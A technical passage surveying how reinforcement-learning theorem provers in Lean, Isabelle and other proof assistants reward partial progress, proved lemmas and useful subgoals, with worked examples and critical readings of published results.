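Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tested this with another prover of 7 billion parameters. They tried three bonuses. The first gave each tactic the fraction by which it reduced the number of open goals, or 0 if the number stayed the same or rose. The second rewarded powerful automatic tactics such as `ring` and `linarith`, and the third was based on the number of tactics in the proof. Training with success or failure alone raised the prover's score on miniF2F from 63.1% to 68.4% at 32 samples. Adding the bonus for fewer goals gave 67.2%, the one for automatic tactics 68.0% and the one based on the number of tactics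 69.2%.

These differences amount to only one to three problems, and the paper gives no measure of spread, so they could easily be due to chance. It's also unclear what the most successful bonus rewarded. The text describes shorter proofs as better, but the printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer ones.

The experiment has little bearing on theorems that the prover cannot yet prove. Ji and colleagues gave the bonuses only for successful proofs, and they trained only on theorems that the prover had already proved in one to four of eight attempts.

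A more basic problem is that good steps often increase the number of open goals. `induction n` turns one goal into two, each easier than the original, and `have h` adds the lemma as a second goal. The number can also fall without much progress. After the induction, closing the n = 0 case takes a single tactic and halves the number of open goals, but nearly all the work remains.

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, used the number of goals to reward tactics whether or not they led to a proof. A tactic that Lean rejects earns 0. Any other tactic earns

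```
reward = 2 · ln(1 + e^(d/2)),   where d = open goals before − open goals after
```

This is always positive, and it is larger when the tactic closes more goals than it opens. For the running example, it gives the following rewards:

| Step | Open goals | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt tactic | Lean rejects it | 0 |
| `induction n` | from 1 to 2 | 0.95 |
| Replacing the goal with "12 divides n³ + 5n" | from 1 to 1 | 1.39 |
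| Proving the case n = 0 after the induction | from 2 to 1 | 1.95 |

The step to a false goal earns more than the induction that leads to a proof.

Rajaee and colleagues started from ReProver, a model that proposes one tactic at a time while a search program assembles the tactics into a proof. They took unfinished proofs from a library of human proofs, had the model propose eight tactics for each, and added the human's tactic if it was missing. These eight or nine tactics formed one GRPO group. The model could therefore learn without finishing any proof itself, but only on theorems that people had already proved.

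Training made the model much better at writing tactics that Lean accepts. The share of accepted tactics rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, and the share of proof states for which Lean accepted none of the proposals fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. But the share of test theorems it proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21%, and from 40.86% to 41.11% on a harder test set.

In a second experiment, Rajaee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. The preferred answer was a tactic that Lean accepted and the other was one that Lean rejected, regardless of the number of goals. In one version, the share of accepted tactics rose to 44.8%, while the share of theorems proved fell to 50.9%. The researchers suspect that the model learned from these pairs to write longer tactics, because length correlated with acceptance.

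The effect of acceptance is small, probably because rejected tactics do little harm in a search. When Lean rejects a tactic, the program tries the next one. Fewer rejections mainly save time, which matches the results. The model trained with GRPO proved about as many theorems as the original within ten minutes, but needed up to 20% less time to reach the same number.

### Paying for new goals as well

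A reward can avoid penalising case splits by paying for them. Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, did this for the proof assistant HOL4. Their prover had 50 moves per attempt and earned these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A tactic creates new subgoals | 0.1 |
| A tactic solves a subgoal | 0.2 |
| Any other move | −0.1 |
| The attempt ends with a proof | 5, or 15 for a theorem the prover rarely proves |
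| The attempt ends without a proof | −5 |

The −5 penalty for failure is meant to discourage the prover from collecting small rewards without proving the theorem, but it may not be enough. Suppose a prover alternates between splitting a goal and solving one of the parts. Over 50 moves it earns 25 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.2 = 7.5, which leaves 2.5 after the penalty. A second prover that finds a proof in 30% of its attempts has an expected final reward of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2, or 1 if a proof earns 15 instead of 5. These figures ignore a small discount for delay. Unless the second prover's step rewards make up the difference, training favours the first, which never finishes a proof.

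Wu and colleagues had some protection against this. Their prover could use only nine tactics, and repeatedly applying one of them to the same goal eventually changes nothing. Each move that changes nothing carries a penalty of 0.1, so in many cases the padding could not continue indefinitely.

The system learned without any human proofs. It proved 132 of 268 theorems not seen in training, while a combination of existing automatic provers in HOL4 proved 112. But the system could also return to earlier unfinished proofs, and its training replayed proofs it had already found, so we cannot tell from the score how much the step rewards contributed.

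### Learning the distance to a proof

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues object to hand-made rewards of this kind, giving examples from Rocq. If a prover is rewarded for making the goal simpler, it can use the tactic `exfalso`, which replaces any goal with `False`. No goal is simpler than `False`, but it can be proved only if the hypotheses contradict each other. If the prover is penalised for errors instead, it can keep calling `simpl`, a simplification tactic that cannot fail, even with nothing to simplify.

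Their system, QEDCartographer, estimates how many tactics are still needed. A goal that needs k more tactics has the value γ^k, where γ is a discount such as 0.9. If several goals are open, the system multiplies their values, which amounts to adding up the numbers of tactics. The value of a goal s then follows from the goals s′ that the best available tactic leaves behind:

```
V(s) = max over tactics of  γ · (product of V(s′) over all resulting goals s′)
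```

Suppose that after `induction n` the case n = 0 needs one more tactic and the step from k to k + 1 needs five. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 0.59, and the product is 0.53, or 0.9⁶. This corresponds to the six remaining tactics, even though the number of open goals has just doubled. When a tactic closes a goal, no subgoals remain and the empty product is 1. A goal one tactic from completion therefore has the value γ, and the formula needs no separate reward for solving it.

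A prover also gains nothing by creating trivial goals and then solving them. Every goal's value is at most 1, so an extra goal cannot raise the product, and solving it only restores the previous product. TacticZero lacks this protection when it chooses which unfinished proof to continue, because it adds up learned scores for how easy each open goal looks. An easy goal can have a positive score, so adding one can make an unfinished proof look better.

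QEDCartographer learns its values mainly from finished proofs. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues split human proofs into proofs of individual goals and kept 15,005 goals whose proofs took three to five tactics. The system first learned these lengths and then updated its estimates with proofs it found itself. If all the proposed tactics for a goal produced errors, the goal got the value 0.

QEDCartographer estimates how many more tactics each unfinished proof needs and uses this estimate to guide its search, leaving the model that proposes tactics unchanged. It adds the estimate to the number of tactics used so far and extends the proof with the smallest total. With a limit of 512 search steps per theorem, it proved 2,445 theorems, about 8% more than the 2,259 that an earlier tool, Proverbot9001, proved with the same limit. On theorems that both tools proved, QEDCartographer's proofs were 26% shorter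 and took 27% fewer search steps to find.

Those figures also reflect a change of search method. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on theorems about a verified C compiler, keeping the search method fixed and changing only how it ranked unfinished proofs. The search proved 22% more theorems when it ranked proofs by the learned values than when it ranked them by the probabilities of the proposed tactics.

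### Estimates in larger provers

Provers built on language models had used such estimates before. According to Rajaee and colleagues, work on GPT-f showed in 2020 that a prover could keep improving by repeatedly training a value function on its own proofs. In 2022 Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced HyperTree Proof Search, in which one network proposes tactics and another, the critic, estimates whether each open goal is provable. The search uses these estimates to choose which goals to work on. The prover later trains on proofs the search finds, so the critic also influences which proofs it learns from.

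LeanProgress, a system from 2025, only guides the proof search and does not change the prover. A language model reads an unfinished Lean proof and predicts how many steps remain, and the search uses the prediction to rank the candidates.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, builds the distance into its reward. Each tactic carries a penalty of 1, so the best proof is the shortest, and the value of a goal estimates the penalty still to come. An unfinished attempt earns nothing for accepted tactics, since each one only adds to the penalty. When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof takes the value from the hardest branch instead of adding up the branches. After `induction n` in the example above, the remaining penalty is therefore 5, whereas QEDCartographer would count 6.

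This choice affects which splits look good. Suppose a goal needs ten more tactics, and the prover can split it into two goals that need five each. Under QEDCartographer's measure, ten tactics still remain, so the split counts as no progress. Under AlphaProof's, which considers only the hardest branch, five remain, so the split counts as substantial progress. A split that removes only a trivial case leaves the hardest branch almost unchanged, so AlphaProof's measure gives it almost no credit. The drawback of this measure is that it ignores how many other goals there are, even though the prover has to prove all of them.

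In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues use a network with 3 billion parameters both to propose tactics and to estimate the value. In training, errors in the value estimate have a weight of only 0.001, against 1 for the choice of tactics. The value mainly steers the search, and it affects what the prover learns indirectly, through the proofs the search finds.

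More search helped AlphaProof much more in number theory than in combinatorics. It solved 38.6% of number theory problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with two minutes of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 61.3% with twelve hours. The same increase raised its success rate in combinatorics only from 11.2% to 13.5%. Hubert and colleagues report these figures for the whole system, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the value estimates.

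A learned estimate can also fail on a false goal that resembles provable ones. For example, "12 divides n³ + 5n" is false but differs from the running example by only one number. In QEDCartographer's training, a goal gets the value 0 only if every proposed tactic produces an error, and a false goal usually has many valid tactics, such as `induction n`. An estimator trained this way could easily give the false goal as high a value as the true one, and the search would then spend time looking for a proof that does not exist.

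## How can a proved lemma earn reward while the theorem stays unproved?

A training system can treat a lemma as a separate theorem and reward its proof even if the prover fails to prove the target theorem. Systems that do this differ in where the lemmas come from and in whether the prover also learns to propose them.

### Choosing the goal after the attempt

The underlying technique is hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. If a program has to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another, the system stores the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot. The program then learns how to move the block even if it never completes the original task.

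*Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) adapted the technique to first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. Its version has no equality sign, so it cannot directly express the identity in the running example. In a simpler example, the axioms might state that Alice is a parent of Bob, that Bob is a parent of Charlie, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To prove that Alice is somebody's grandparent, the prover assumes that she is nobody's grandparent and combines this with the axioms. Each combination gives a new statement, called a clause, and the proof is complete when the prover derives a contradiction.

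A search that runs out of time may still have derived thousands of clauses. In the family example, one could be "every child of Bob is a grandchild of Alice", which follows from the axioms. Another could be "no child of Alice has a child", which follows from the axioms and the assumption. The second clause is false because the assumption is false, but its derivation is still a valid proof that it follows from the prover's starting statements. Aygün and colleagues can therefore use either clause as a training goal with a known proof.

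Their prover uses a neural network to help choose which clause to work on next. They train the network to estimate how likely a clause is to appear in the derivation of a given goal. For a goal chosen in hindsight, the clauses in its derivation are positive examples, and other clauses from the same search are negative. Without hindsight, the only goal is a contradiction, so a search that never reaches one provides no positive examples.

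With hindsight, a single search provides more examples than the network can use. Aygün and colleagues select goals by size, meaning the number of symbols in the clause. The contradiction has size 0, so they expect small clauses to be more relevant. The share of examples for goals of size s is roughly

```
w(s) = 1/ln(s + e) − 1/ln(s + e + 1),   where e ≈ 2.718
```

This weighting gives about 4.9% of the examples to clauses of size 3 and only 0.05% to clauses of size 100, but the weights fall slowly enough that all sizes above 300 together get about 17%. Size is a crude guide to relevance, since a short clause can be trivial.

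The experiment used 1,116 conjectures in 20 domains from TPTP, a standard problem library for automated provers. The system started with no proofs and spent seven days trying to prove them and learning from its attempts. Aygün and colleagues compared it with E, a leading prover with many hand-made search rules.

| Prover | Conjectures proved |
|---|---|
| Basic search without learning | 490 |
| Learning from finished proofs only | 753 |
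| Learning with hindsight goals | 949 |
| E, after one hour per conjecture | 935 |
| E, after seven days per conjecture | 972 |

The two learning provers differ only in their use of hindsight, so the gain of 196 conjectures is good evidence that the extra goals helped. Two-thirds of the gain came from two domains, where the number of proofs rose from 20 to 152 out of 278 conjectures. In another domain, with nine conjectures, the prover that learned only from finished proofs found none in seven days, so it had no outcome reward to learn from. The prover that used hindsight proved all nine.

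The comparison with E is harder to interpret. The learning system ran 1,000 search processes and trained ten networks for each domain, while E generated clauses about 26 times as fast. Aygün and colleagues also counted proofs of conjectures the system had practised on. This is reasonable if the aim is to prove a fixed list, because memorising old proofs doesn't prove the remaining conjectures. But it doesn't show how well the trained prover would do on a new list.

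### A proof as a tree of lemmas

A search by contradiction produces clauses as by-products, whereas a language model can learn to propose lemmas for use in a proof. *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) showed this with ProD-RL, a system for the proof assistant Isabelle. While writing a proof, the model can state a lemma and use it immediately. It must then prove the lemma separately, and may propose further lemmas in that proof. The lemmas form a tree with the original theorem at its root.

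For the running example, a tree might look like this:

```
Target:   6 ∣ n³ + 5n                          follows from A and B
 ├── A:   6 ∣ (n−1)n(n+1)                      proved
 └── B:   n³ + 5n = (n−1)n(n+1) + 6n           not proved
```

Suppose the prover missed the case n = 0 when proving B. The target then has no complete proof, although the argument from A and B to the target is sound.

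Dong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correctness. A proof is locally correct if the checker accepts it when it may use the proposed lemmas as facts. To test this, the system replaces each lemma's proof with `sorry`, which Isabelle accepts, as Lean does. A proof is globally correct if all the lemmas it depends on, directly or indirectly, also have correct proofs. In the example, the target's proof is only locally correct, while A's is globally correct.

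Every globally correct proof earns a reward of 1, and every other proof earns 0. The model can therefore train on the proof of lemma A while the target theorem remains unproved. Proofs from different attempts can also be combined, so if another attempt proves lemma B, the two lemmas together complete the theorem's proof.

The system does not discard the target's proof either, because proposing A and B was a good idea even though the proof of B failed. A second model, the value function V, learns to predict the reward for a statement, which amounts to its chance of a complete proof. The weight of a proof in training is then

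```
w = γ^h · V(lemma 1) · … · V(lemma k)    if the proof is locally correct
w = 0                                    otherwise
```

Here h is the proof's length and γ is just below 1, so a length of 200 lowers the weight by about 10%. If the chance of a proof under V is 90% for A and 40% for B, the target's proof gets a weight of 0.36 before the reduction for length. A's own proof gets almost full weight if it proposes no further lemmas.

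For each locally correct proof that proposes lemmas, the system adds a second training example in which those lemmas are already available. The model learns from this example how to use the lemmas, separately from how to come up with them. The training data also include the human proofs of the same theorems.

### Why easy lemmas earn little

Rewarding proved lemmas could lead a prover to propose trivial ones, as in the earlier example where ten trivial lemmas earned more than the theorem. ProD-RL mostly avoids this because a theorem's proof earns no bonus for proposing more lemmas. V is at most 1, so an extra lemma cannot raise the weight.

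Two filters remove other unhelpful proposals. If a locally correct proof still works without a lemma, the system deletes that lemma from the proof. For example, it would delete "6 divides 12" from a proof that doesn't need it. If a lemma directly implies the theorem, the system discards the whole example. Otherwise, the model could propose the theorem itself as a lemma, and the resulting proof would count as locally correct.

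Among the remaining proofs, the weights are higher for those whose lemmas are likely to be proved. This preference for easy lemmas is useful because the lemmas must also be enough to prove the theorem. A proof that has one easy lemma and leaves nearly all the difficulty in another gets a low weight, since V should be low for the hard one. This depends on V being accurate. If V is too high for a false lemma, the model will train on a proof that nobody can complete.

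The rule lets the model train on proofs of useless lemmas. In one attempt, it had to show that the shortest path from a point in a graph to itself has length 0. It proposed and proved the lemma that the shortest path between two points is no longer than any other path between them, but its proof of the theorem contained mistakes. The theorem's proof got a weight of 0, so the model received no reward for proposing the lemma, but it still trained on the lemma's proof as a separate example. Such training might improve the prover's general skill, but the system does not measure whether the lemma would have helped with the theorem.

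### Results inside and outside the training distribution

Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large library of Isabelle proofs. They tested it on separate parts of the archive, after removing many of the lemmas people had written for the test theorems. In a preliminary test with another model, removing these lemmas lowered the share of theorems proved in four attempts from 39.7% to 35.7%, so having the right lemmas helps even when the prover still has to finish the proof.

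The main comparison covers four models, two trained only on human proofs and two trained further with reinforcement learning. In each pair, only one model could propose lemmas. The scores are percentages of theorems proved, with 16 attempts per theorem on the archive and 64 on miniF2F.

| Test set | Human proofs, no proposals | Reinforcement learning, no proposals | Human proofs, with proposals | ProD-RL |
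|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the archive | 43.4 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| Archive entries added after April 2023 | 39.4 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
| miniF2F test problems | 40.6 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

On the held-out part, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model that proposes lemmas from 40.8% to 45.5%, but learning to propose lemmas from human proofs had first lowered it by 2.6 points. ProD-RL scored only 2.1 points higher than the best model without lemma proposals, a difference of about 90 of 4,300 theorems. On the newer entries, the difference shrank to 0.1 points. On miniF2F, ProD-RL did slightly worse than the simplest model and failed to propose meaningful lemmas. Dong and colleagues suspect that such competition problems rarely need a hierarchy of lemmas.

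Reinforcement learning without proposed lemmas did not help on any of the three test sets, which suggests that the lemmas account for ProD-RL's gain. Of the lemmas the model proved during training, 37.7% were not in the original data. Some of these only rephrased existing lemmas, and few contained a complex idea. Most of the gain came from theorems whose human proofs had a shallow tree of lemmas. Both kinds of model did poorly on theorems with deeper trees.

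The experiments do not isolate the effect of rewarding lemmas under unproved theorems. That would require a model that proposes lemmas but trains only on complete proofs of the original theorems. Dong and colleagues did vary the number of rounds of reinforcement learning. The model improved on its starting point at every number they tested, but it scored lower after 15 rounds than after 10, and highest after 20. Given these fluctuations, a difference of 0.1 points is weak evidence of an effect.

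### Subgoals as training theorems

A small prover doesn't have to find the lemmas itself if a stronger general model can plan the proof. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang et al., 2023) introduced this division of labour. A language model drafts a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a formal sketch with gaps, which an automatic prover then tries to fill. The Lean file for the running example is such a sketch, with a `sorry` in place of the lemma's proof.

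*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses these sketches to produce training data. The general model DeepSeek-V3 plans a proof and writes a series of `have` statements, each ending in `sorry`. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tries to fill each gap. The system also turns every subgoal into two training theorems, one with the earlier subgoals as premises and one without them.

Suppose the sketch for the running example first states A and then, as a second subgoal, that 6 divides (n−1)n(n+1) + 6n. The two versions of the second subgoal are:

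```
theorem with_premise (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1)) :
    6 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) + 6*n := by
  exact dvd_add h (dvd_mul_right 6 n)

theorem without_premise (n : ℕ) :
    6 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) + 6*n := by
  sorry
```

The proof takes one line when A is given as a premise, but otherwise the prover also has to discover and prove A or find another argument. Ren and colleagues add both the easier and the harder version of the subgoal to expert iteration, where a proof of a subgoal becomes training data even if the original theorem stays unproved.

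A later stage of training, which teaches the model to plan and prove in one response, has stricter requirements. Ren and colleagues pair DeepSeek-V3's written plan with a complete formal proof, using only theorems that the small prover could not prove directly but whose subgoals it had all proved separately. This gave them a few hundred examples. If the prover proves subgoal A but not subgoal B, the proof of A can still enter expert iteration, but the target theorem provides no example of a successful plan.

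The final stage is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Early in this stage, the model's proofs often departed from its plans, so Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward, which penalises a proof that leaves out any of the planned lemmas. If the model plans to use lemma A but then proves the target by induction, it can lose reward for a correct proof. They say the consistency reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems with long proofs, but give no figures comparing training with and without it. The reward also gives no separate credit for proving a lemma, since it only compares the plan with the final text.

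The finished model, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% within 8,192. During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 220 of the 244 miniF2F problems set aside for practice, so splitting theorems into subgoals can lead to many complete proofs. The main results do not include a model trained without the subgoals, so it is less clear how much the final model gained from practising on them.

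### Learning from the unfinished parts

The unproved parts of an attempt can also become training theorems. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Lean tactic `extract_goal` to failed proofs to turn each remaining goal into a separate statement that includes its hypotheses. In the running example, B would become a new training theorem, and the prover may find a proof when it attempts B alone.

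An extracted goal may be false, so the system also adds its negation. If an attempt had replaced the target with "12 divides n³ + 5n", the prover could practise on the negation, prove it with n = 1, and so learn to recognise false goals. This precaution matters because many training statements are already wrong. People who inspected a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier dataset found that more than 80% were incorrect translations of the original problems.

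Lin and colleagues also ask a language model to write simpler problems for theorems the prover has not solved and harder variants of those it has solved. Another program translates the new problems into Lean, and further models filter out statements that seem trivial. If a statement seems false, only its negation is kept. Simpler problems can cover ideas that never appeared in a failed attempt, but they may have little to do with what stopped the prover.

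Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters, proved 88.1% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, against 82.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But it also learned from proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written, practised correcting its own errors, and averaged the weights of different models. Lin and colleagues do not test the extracted goals separately, so it is unknown how much training on them helped. After training, they used such goals to repair proofs by isolating an unsolved goal, having the prover solve it and putting the solution back into the proof. This raised the success rate by one to two percentage points for the same computing budget.

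Neither system uses unsolved theorems in its reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues select theorems that the model can solve at least sometimes, and Lin and colleagues require a success rate above 0% and at most 75%. The subgoals therefore have to make a theorem solvable in the earlier stages before reinforcement learning can use it.

### Retraining in the middle of a problem

Most systems finish training before they attempt a test problem. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a prover that can also learn from its attempts at the problem it is trying to solve. This is useful for a hard theorem because the prover practises on lemmas from plans for proving that theorem.

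The Aristotle system first writes an informal proof, splits it into short lemmas, and translates them into Lean. A search program then tries to prove the lemmas, followed by the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks the proved lemmas and writes a new list that keeps them and adds others. The new list might break the remaining argument into smaller steps or follow a different strategy.

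Between rounds of attempts, the system can retrain the prover on records of its searches, including those for the lemmas. In the running example, the prover could learn from its proof of A before trying B again. If two plans require similar lemmas, what the prover learns from one can help with the other. The Harmonic Team reports that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original had not solved with the same amount of search, and that retraining sped up work on lemmas. The team gives no figures for either effect.

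Aristotle's ordinary training also uses hindsight. When a search proves a goal below the main theorem, the system can treat that goal as if it had been the main theorem. An attempt at B might prove the case n = 0 and fail on n = k + 1. The n = 0 case could then become a training theorem, but the system's filter for trivial proofs would probably remove it.

The full system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. To do this, it used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel plans, repeated revisions and a separate solver for geometry. The result shows that the combination works, but it doesn't show how much the retraining contributed.

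### One failed attempt under four methods

If the prover has proved A, has not proved B, and can derive the target from both, the methods extract different training material from the attempt:

| Method | From lemma A | From lemma B | From the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProD-RL | Its proof | Nothing until it has a correct proof | The argument from A and B, with a weight that depends on V |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Its proof | A statement to try again | A statement to try again, but no example of a successful plan |
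| Goedel-Prover-V2 | No new theorem from `extract_goal` | The statement and its negation | Simpler problems from a language model |
| Aristotle | Its proof | Proofs of any nontrivial parts | No finished proof, but a revised list of lemmas |

Only ProD-RL directly reinforces the choice of A and B before both have proofs. This matters if the prover's main weakness is finding lemmas. If the prover already has a good plan but cannot carry it out, practice on the separate subgoals may be more useful.

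Newer work applies hindsight to plans as well as lemmas. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) represents plans as hierarchies with several levels of detail and constructs training examples for them in hindsight. The paper applies one version of the method, designed for problems with a reliable checker, to proofs in Lean.

Other recent systems split theorems into lemmas without training on the results. Delta Prover, for example, breaks problems into parts and repairs failed proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes it as competitive with specialised provers on standard benchmarks without any additional training. A fair test of lemma rewards therefore has to give the untrained prover the same opportunity to split the theorem. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from splitting could be credited to the training.

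## How can a system measure whether a lemma helps?

A prover can earn a reward for a lemma that is true, fully proved and useless. For the running example, compare these three:

```
Product lemma:      6 ∣ (n−1)n(n+1)
Trivial lemma:      6 ∣ 12
Restated theorem:   6 ∣ 5n + n³
```

The product lemma leaves only a little algebra to do. The trivial lemma is irrelevant to n³ + 5n. The restated theorem is the target with its two terms swapped, so it immediately implies the target but is just as hard to prove. A system could ask a language model which lemma looks promising, but it can also measure whether a lemma helps without relying on anyone's judgment.

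### Do simpler lemmas imply the theorem?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, score a set of lemmas before anyone has proved them. Their system works in Lean and proves that programs meet their specifications. A language model proposes lemmas L₁, …, L_k for a goal G and writes a proof of G that uses every one of them. The proposal then gets the score S:

```
S = v · r

v = 1   if Lean accepts the proof of G from L₁, …, L_k
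        and a counterexample search refutes none of the lemmas
v = 0   otherwise

r = max(1 − D/d(G), 0)
D = T · ln( e^(d(L₁)/T) + … + e^(d(L_k)/T) )
```

The factor v excludes false lemmas, such as "12 divides n³ + 5n", and lemmas that don't imply the goal.

The factor r measures how much simpler the lemmas are. Here d counts the operators in a statement, including quantifiers such as "for every", logical connectives, arithmetic operations and functions from the program. D combines the lemmas' counts into one number. For a single lemma, D equals that lemma's count. For several lemmas, D is somewhat larger than the largest count, and the constant T controls by how much.

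One of Li and colleagues' examples is a program that finds the only number that occurs once in a list. The goal has 18 operators, and the model splits it into two lemmas, one with 7 operators and the other with 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and r is 1 − 8.3/18, or 0.54. With T = 5, D is about 11 and r falls to 0.39.

The target theorem of the running example has five operators: "for every n", "divides", the power, the plus sign and the multiplication in 5n. Each lemma on its own gets the following score:

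| Lemma | Operators | v | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ∣ (n−1)n(n+1) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 ∣ 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 ∣ 5n + n³ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 ∣ n³ − n | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The trivial lemma and the restated theorem both correctly score 0, the first because the target does not follow from it and the second because it is no simpler than the target. (A model that could already prove the target might score 0.8 by mentioning "6 divides 12" in its proof, but it would have the theorem anyway.) The product lemma also scores 0, because it has one more operator than the target. The last row has the same fact with the product multiplied out, and it scores 0.2 although only the notation has changed.

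Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they computed r for lemmas that people had written. For theorems about program correctness, r was positive in 9 of 14 cases, including the theorem that merge sort returns a sorted list, where it was 0.50. But r was zero for all ten theorems from Mathlib and for eight more abstract theorems from a computer science library. A program's specification often expands into many operators, and a lemma can isolate one part of it. Many mathematical theorems are short, and their lemmas are longer. Proofs by induction, for example, often need a stronger statement than the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues therefore do not offer the score as a general measure for mathematics.

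### Does the score predict finished proofs?

The model that makes these proposals has 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it on 281,000 lemma proposals and 151,000 proof completions generated with larger models. They then trained it with GRPO, using S as the reward for proposing lemmas. A proposal can therefore earn a reward even if its lemmas remain unproved.

The system proved 62.0% of 427 verification tasks, compared with 23.8% for the best earlier prover. Li and colleagues caution that the computing budgets were not equal. Their system searched repeatedly for up to 30 minutes per run, while most of the other provers made 128 independent attempts.

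Rewarding the score contributed little to this success. On Verina, a benchmark with 189 of the tasks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32 runs per task, and the gain was between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points at every number of runs tested. The score's share of that gain may be smaller still, because the same training stage included more practice on proof completions. Li and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run. Splitting the goal into lemmas helped far more. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the proofs, it solved 19.6% of the tasks without lemmas, 54.4% with lemmas from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and 58.2% with lemmas from the trained model.

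Li and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts success. For each Verina task, they recorded the raw score, which measures the difficulty left after the split and is lower for simpler lemmas. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved task, the solved task has the lower raw score about 90% of the time. This association is strong, but it may partly reflect which tasks were easy to begin with, since a short, easy task will have little difficulty left under almost any split. Comparing two splits of the same theorem would be more relevant to a training reward.

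### Theorems that are general and hard to prove again

The decomposition score needs a target, so a system that explores without one has to judge theorems by other properties. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) uses generality and reprovability.

Their prover works in propositional logic, which deals with statements built from words such as "not" and "implies". It starts with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". When it reaches a theorem, it treats that theorem as if it had been the goal and trains on the steps that led there. After each generation of training, the system picks a few of these theorems and lets the prover use them as single steps.

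A theorem fails the generality test if substituting formulas for variables in another discovered theorem produces it. For example, replacing A with "A implies B" in "A implies A" produces "(A implies B) implies (A implies B)", so the system keeps only "A implies A".

Reprovability is an estimate of how often the current prover can prove the theorem again. If the prover has tried the theorem a times and succeeded s times, the estimate is

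```
p = (s + 1) / (a + 2)
```

The system prioritizes theorems with a low p, since making a hard theorem available as a single step saves the most work. Adding 1 to the successes and 2 to the tries keeps p from dropping too low after only a few failures. A theorem that failed in both of two tries gets 0.25, while one that succeeded in 5 of 100 tries gets 0.06 and has priority. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a similar pool of proved lemmas, which records how hard each proof was and can supply the hardest ones.

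In the running example, these criteria reject the trivial lemma "6 divides 12" both because it is a special case of "6 divides 6k" and because any prover can prove it again. The product lemma does well if the prover rarely finds its proof. But the restated theorem does at least as well, because it is general and as hard to prove as the target. This does little harm in Ota and colleagues' system, because a theorem becomes a candidate only after the prover has proved it, and by then the target is practically proved too.

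Over six generations, the system found tens of thousands of theorems and selected 38. Its discoveries included nine of 30 textbook problems (30%). OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 23% in one attempt each. When Ota and colleagues gave the 38 theorems to GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5 as lemmas, those models proved more of the problems. For example, GPT-5 had failed to show that "A implies B" and "B implies C" together give "A implies C", but succeeded with two of the selected theorems, one of them a long formula with no obvious purpose.

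The experiment shows that the selected theorems can help a different prover. But the baseline used no lemmas, rather than 38 theorems chosen at random or by another rule, so it is unclear how much the two criteria contributed. Neither criterion measures whether later proofs use the theorem, and a true but pointless formula can also be general and hard to prove again.

### Counting reuse

A more direct measure is the number of proofs in which a lemma appears. The product lemma should score high, since it also helps to prove that 6 divides n³ + 11n. The restated theorem would appear in the proof of the target and probably nowhere else.

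*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such counts to maintain a library of fewer than 100 lemmas. When the library is full, the system removes the lemmas that recent proofs used least. It proved 19 of 66 number theory problems from PutnamBench, while Hilbert, an earlier system without a lasting library, proved 8 with the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two systems also split theorems differently, so the library may not explain the whole gain.

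LEGO-Prover, a system for Isabelle, was meant to solve harder problems by building up reusable lemmas. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined its published logs and found that only one of more than 20,000 lemmas appeared word for word in two solutions. Preventing the system from sharing lemmas between problems made little difference to its success rate.

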